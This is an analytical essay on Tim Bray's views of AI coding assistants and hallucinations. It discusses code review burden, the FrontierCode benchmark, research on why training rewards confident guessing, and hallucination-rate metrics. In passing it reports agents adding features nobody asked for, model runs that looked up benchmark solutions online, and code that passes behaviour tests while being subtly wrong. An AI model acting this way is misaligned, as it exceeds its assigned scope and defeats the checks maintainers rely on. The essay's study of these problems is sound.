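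Bray found that Sayre's pull requests took as long to review as those he was used to and caused about as much argument. He saw "a big problem" in this. If a maintainer can review eight changes a day, and models raise the number contributors send from eight to forty, the project can still accept at most eight, and the backlog grows by thirty-two a day.

Maintainers will presumably leave most of such a queue unread. Bray himself said he gives a substantial pull request from a stranger a 120-second sanity check, and one that fails is unlikely to get any more attention. He gave Sayre's a serious look because he knew Sayre. This is sensible, but it means that Bray's good results come from a contributor he had selected for competence, so they are weak evidence of what an average user of Claude would send.

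Bray also acknowledged that Quamina is a hobby project and called his results "not conclusive". He did not believe claims of tenfold productivity gains, at least not gains sustainable at scale. If executives asked him, he would suggest pointing a model at "well-delimited non-strategic issues and optimizations", with no shortcuts on review or automated testing. This advice distinguishes between kinds of task, rather than kinds of software as his 2025 forecast did, which fits what happened to Quamina better.

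Sayre wrote that he "would never bother to type out these patches by hand", and Bray thought he probably wouldn't have either. If so, Claude didn't save them much time on these changes, but it made Quamina faster than it would otherwise have been, a benefit that a comparison of hours would miss.

### Are invented functions the least harmful kind?

In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, Willison (2025) gave an earlier and blunter version of Bray's view that code is a special case. He was responding to developers who had lost confidence in models after one invented a function or a whole software library. He argued that these hallucinations are the least harmful because the programmer runs the code, gets an error at once, and either fixes the code or passes the error back to the model. He was more concerned about code that runs without an error but does the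 wrong thing. Model-written code usually looks excellent, so people may skip the checks, and he told programmers to try out the code themselves even when it passes its tests.

The software engineer Chris Krycho replied about a week later in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*. He granted all of this for the sake of argument, but thought it justified the developers Willison was scolding. Whether a function exists is about the most basic thing one can know about code, and a tool can check it without running anything. Krycho argued that a model that gets this wrong will certainly get subtler things wrong too, so a crash in confidence is "exactly the right response". He took no position on whether models are useful to professionals, but thought that if they are, it is because those professionals have learned to expect errors everywhere.

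Willison and Krycho hardly disagree about the facts. Willison asks how much damage an invented function does, while Krycho asks what it indicates about the rest of the code. An invented function can do no damage and still be a sign of other problems in the code.

How bad a sign an invented name is depends on whether errors of that kind go together with errors in logic. In a human programmer they probably do, since carelessness causes both. According to another reply, which Willison (2025) posted on his blog, inventing a library unsettles people because it is such an inhuman error, one that would be "almost unforgivably careless" in a person. But a model may invent a name because the name is a reasonable guess, and still get the logic right. The programmer Steve Yegge found agents' guesses so reasonable that he adopted them. In a passage Willison reproduced, Yegge describes watching agents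 use his command-line tool, Beads, and implementing whatever commands they tried until nearly every guess was correct.

Users are also becoming less likely to see Krycho's warning sign. Willison noted that agents already spot invented functions and correct them without help, so the user sees only code that runs and never learns that the model invented anything. The code may still contain subtle errors. In Bray's pointer function, for example, Claude used only real Go functions, and the only serious doubt about the code came from a reader who knew how garbage collectors can behave.

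Willison's claim also has an exception. If a criminal has published a malicious library under a name that models tend to invent, installing it produces no error, and the invention is no longer harmless.

### Whether a maintainer would merge it

Bray's pull requests came from one contributor to one project. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition, also tests whether a maintainer would accept a change, but across many projects. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) described the first version in June. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks based on 36 projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They decided which faults would stop them from merging a change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero, and the others earn points for qualities such as style and readability.

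Several of the criteria address complaints that Bray relayed. The graders run the model's own tests on the unrepaired program, where they should fail, to catch tests that don't test anything. Another check limits which files a model may edit and how much it may change, which would penalise agents that add features on their own, as Baldawa's did.

In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored only 13.4 per cent on the 50 hardest tasks. Later in June, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported 29.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5. Scores from later versions of the benchmark may not be comparable, because the rules changed. For instance, Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that version 1.1 gives zero to runs that used the internet unfairly, such as by looking up the solution.

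Under the original rules, an acceptable change can earn less than full marks, so the share of acceptable changes is at least as high as the score. If version 2.0 works the same way, Fable 5.2's score of 49.1 per cent means that about half or more of its changes would be fit to merge.

In one task, Lu and colleagues asked for a single function to print all of a program's warnings. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly. The output was identical, so a test of behaviour would pass. But if somebody later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go to the new place. Costanza had objected to Bray's pointer keys on similar grounds, since they too work only while something else in the system stays the same.

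Bray accepted most of what Sayre sent him, but Sayre had already thrown out Claude's bad ideas. When Bray objected to something, Sayre told Claude to fix it or edited the code by hand. Bray's high acceptance rate may therefore make Claude's work sound better than the benchmark does.

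## His prediction that hallucinations cannot be eliminated

In his post *GenAI Predictions*, Bray predicted that nobody would get rid of hallucinations. He published it between early September 2025, when OpenAI released a paper he relied on, and the end of October, when he reviewed Grokipedia. He read the paper as showing that hallucinations are inevitable as long as companies train models in the current way. He also reasoned that if anyone could remove them, the experts at the AI companies would already have done so, given how much money they have.

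### How training produces confident errors

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They also asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none got the title or the year right.

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a vast body of text and becomes a base model. Bray had blamed bad training data in 2023. Kalai and colleagues agree that the data contain errors and half-truths, but they prove that the usual training objective would lead to errors even if every sentence in the data were true.

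Their proof compares writing with sorting a list of statements, half of them true and half plausible errors. A base model can sort them by accepting those it rates as fairly probable and rejecting the rest. A model that wrote only true statements would sort almost perfectly, so where reliable sorting is impossible, writing without errors is impossible too. The model's error rate in writing is roughly at least twice its error rate in sorting, so if it missorts 10 per cent of the statements, at least about 20 per cent of what it writes will be wrong.

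Correct spelling follows patterns, so a model can tell good spelling from bad, and base models rarely misspell words. But a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name or career, so a model can learn it only if the date appears in its training data, preferably several times. Kalai and colleagues use an old statistical method, due to Alan Turing, that uses the share of facts appearing exactly once in a sample to estimate how many facts are missing from it. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This fits Bray's experience with GPT-3, which gave decent introductions to his historical topics but failed on the details.

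In the second stage, developers train the base model to be a useful assistant and compare it with rivals on benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for "I don't know". The others gave a point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure.

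Suppose a model has an answer that is 60 per cent likely to be right, and a right answer scores 1 point. If wrong answers and abstentions both score 0, guessing scores 0.6 points on average, so the model should guess. This holds even if the answer is only 5 per cent likely to be right. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, guessing scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. In general, if a wrong answer loses *k* points, guessing is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above *k*/(*k* + 1). The threshold is 75 per cent for a penalty of 3 points and 90 per cent for a penalty of 9.

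Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt such penalties and to state the threshold in each question. They don't think a few extra hallucination tests would be enough, because most scores would still come from benchmarks that reward guessing. This part of their explanation is an argument about incentives, and they did not retrain a model under the new scoring to see whether it hallucinated less.

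The proposal also assumes that a model can tell a 60 per cent guess from a 90 per cent one. There is some evidence that it can. OpenAI's measurements, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as a base model and became less so after further training. This counts against Bray's 2024 view that models lack a faculty of estimation. GPT-4 seems to have had something like one, at least for that kind of question, and to have lost part of it in the further training.

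### Whether Bray read the paper fairly

Bray's reading is right about base models, and the paper's result is even stronger than he needed. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis doesn't depend on next-word prediction or on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It also covers models that reason at length or search for documents, so a new architecture or a search engine would not by itself make a model an exception.

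But they reject the idea that hallucinations are inevitable in every system. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the program never hallucinates. It would have little commercial value, but it shows that a system can avoid false answers by declining to give any it cannot support.

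So Bray's forecast depends heavily on the qualification "in the current way". If developers keep rewarding guesses, the paper supports him. If they change the scoring, the paper gives a reason to expect fewer hallucinations, though probably not zero. With any finite penalty, a model should still answer at some level of confidence below certainty. Even if a wrong answer lost 99 points, a model would benefit from giving answers that were 99.5 per cent likely to be right, and about one in 200 of those would be false.

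### Why nobody has removed them yet

Bray's second reason, that capable people would have succeeded by now, depends on how soon one would expect success. When he made the forecast, ChatGPT was less than three years old. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that hallucinations cannot be eliminated. If a solution, assuming one is possible, had a 30 per cent chance of being found in that time, the failure to find one should raise that 50 per cent to only 59. If the chance of finding it was 90 per cent, the figure should rise to 91. Bray would need the chance of finding a solution to be something like 90 per cent, and he would have to explain why the problem should have been that easy.

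His first reason makes this harder to argue. According to the OpenAI paper, companies have been competing on tests that reward guessing. If so, the experts have spent much of their money pushing models the wrong way, and their failure is weaker evidence of what they could do with better incentives. Bray could answer that the incentives will last because customers prefer a product that always answers. That is a reasonable argument about business, but it gives no reason to think the problem is technically insoluble.

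Elimination is also an extremely strict standard. *Innovation*, a theoretical paper from 2026, describes the framework that Kalai and Santosh Vempala used in 2024 for their first proof that certain models must hallucinate. In this framework, a fact is any statement that could appear in the kind of documents the model was trained on, and a model hallucinates if it gives any other statement a probability above zero, even one in a billion. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates if it produces a true sentence that Wikipedia lacks, but not if it repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes. A proof that models must hallucinate in this sense does little to show whether a chatbot will get Bray's job title wrong.

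Testing also could not confirm that hallucinations had been eliminated. If a model gave 3,000 correct answers in a row, a statistician could say with 95 per cent confidence only that its error rate was below about one in 1,000. Bray's forecast would be correct even if a chatbot was wrong only once in 10,000 answers, which would make it more reliable than most reference books. It is more useful for most users to know how often a model is wrong and whether it declines to answer when it should.

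### The price of saying "I don't know"

*KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests models' descriptions of people, places and other entities, shows how much declining to answer can reduce hallucinations. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave a description that matched the entity for 38.80 per cent of the questions. Llama hallucinated on 30.00 per cent and Gemma on 58.67 per cent, because Llama declined to answer far more often.

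Models that abstain too readily are less useful. In the same benchmark, GPT-5-Mini declined 49.67 per cent of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.40 per cent. Many people would switch to another product if a model refused half their questions. *KGHaluBench* recommends what it calls constructive abstention, in which the model also tells the user where to find reliable information. That would give users something like the list of pages that Bray liked in Bing's footnotes.

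### What a hallucination rate measures

The company Artificial Analysis runs the best-known factual benchmark that scores abstentions differently from wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* introduced it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions in fields such as law, medicine and engineering. Models must answer from memory, without a search tool. The main score, the Omniscience Index, adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and does neither for an abstention. On a scale from −100 to 100, the best model at launch, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Only two others scored above zero, which means the rest gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

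Under the rule above, a penalty of one point makes guessing worthwhile whenever the answer is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. The guess in the earlier example, at 60 per cent, would still earn 0.2 points on average. The index therefore discourages wild guesses but still rewards many doubtful ones.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. In June 2026, the commenter aesthesia explained the problem in a Hacker News discussion started by oshrimpton (2026), using two imaginary models that each face 100 questions. The example leaves out partly correct answers. The first three rows of this table are aesthesia's figures.

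| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 20 |
| Abstentions | 30 | 60 |
| Hallucination rate | 20 of 50 = 40% | 20 of 80 = 25% |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 20 of 70 = 29% | 20 of 40 = 50% |
| Omniscience Index | 30 | 0 |

Both models make 20 false statements. Model B has the lower hallucination rate, yet an answer from B is as likely to be false as true, while an answer from A is right about 71 per cent of the time. Another commenter, grayhatter, thought that reporting B's record as 25 per cent was "obviously malicious". That seems unfair, since the measure has a published definition, but grayhatter had a point about users, who want to know how likely the answer they have been given is to be false. The hallucination rate ranks these two models the wrong way round for that purpose.

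The rate is still useful for questions that no model could answer from memory. A commenter called sudosysgen noted that these include questions about anything that happened after a model's training data ends. A bigger model has no advantage on them, and the only good response without a search is to abstain.

### The figures in 2026

A blog post quoted in the same discussion gave AA-Omniscience hallucination rates for several leading models in June 2026. GLM-5.2 had the lowest, at 28 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 36 and Claude Fable 5 at 48. GPT-5.5 was at 86 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 94, so when DeepSeek's model did not have the right answer, it admitted this only about 6 per cent of the time. The leading companies have since released newer models.

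These figures provide no evidence that models become more willing to abstain as they become more capable. Fable 5 was the more capable of the two Claude models and did more than twice as well on FrontierCode's hardest tasks, but its hallucination rate was 12 percentage points higher. It may still have made fewer false statements, because the rate is a share of only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. To use invented accuracy figures, if Opus 4.8 answered 50 of 100 questions correctly and Fable 5 answered 65, Opus would give 18 wrong answers (36 per cent of the remaining 50) and Fable about 17 (48 per cent of the remaining 35).

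A commenter called in-silico suggested one reason for such a pattern. When a model misses only the hardest questions, those may also be the ones where it is hardest for it to recognise a bad guess. If so, further progress could make the rate look worse even as the product improves.

The commenter who quoted the figures, solid_fuel, already believed from earlier research that hallucinations were probably unfixable, but had not realised that the rates were so high. The spread from 28 to 94 per cent is at least partly evidence against that belief. All five models were current in the same month, so the difference presumably has a lot to do with how their developers trained them. The figures support a modest version of Bray's forecast, since even the best model guessed wrongly on more than a quarter of the questions it failed to answer correctly. They don't show that the rate cannot fall much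 further.

### If every output is a hallucination

Some software developers think the word "hallucination" is misleading. In *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, Fowler (2025) passed on the view of a former colleague, Rebecca Parsons, that hallucinations are the main feature of language models rather than a bug. On this view, everything a model produces is a hallucination, and people find some of them useful.

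Parsons is right that the same process generates true sentences and false ones. Meta's assistant wrote that Bray had left Google, which was true, and that he had been a vice president there, which was false, and it produced both claims in the same way. But if all output is hallucination, every model has a hallucination rate of 100 per cent, and Bray's forecast becomes true by definition. The term would also no longer distinguish Llama from Gemma in the comparison above, though one misled its users about twice as often as the other.

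Her view is more useful as advice. Fowler concluded that people should often ask a model the same question more than once, and at least three times if the answer is a number, because the differences between the answers can be as useful as the answers. He compared this with the way structural engineers allow for factors they cannot measure. Repeating a question also gives users a crude version of the error bars that Bray wanted. It would have exposed the error about Kalai's birthday, where three attempts produced three dates. It would fail where a model repeats the same mistake, as it might with a common misconception, so agreement between answers is weaker evidence that they are right than disagreement is that some are wrong.

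In his February 2026 post, Bray neither repeated nor withdrew the forecast. He still expected generated code to need skilled reviewers. He also noted that enthusiasts all promise much better tools next year, and argued that if they are right, there is little reason to rush in now and get locked into tools that will soon be out of date.
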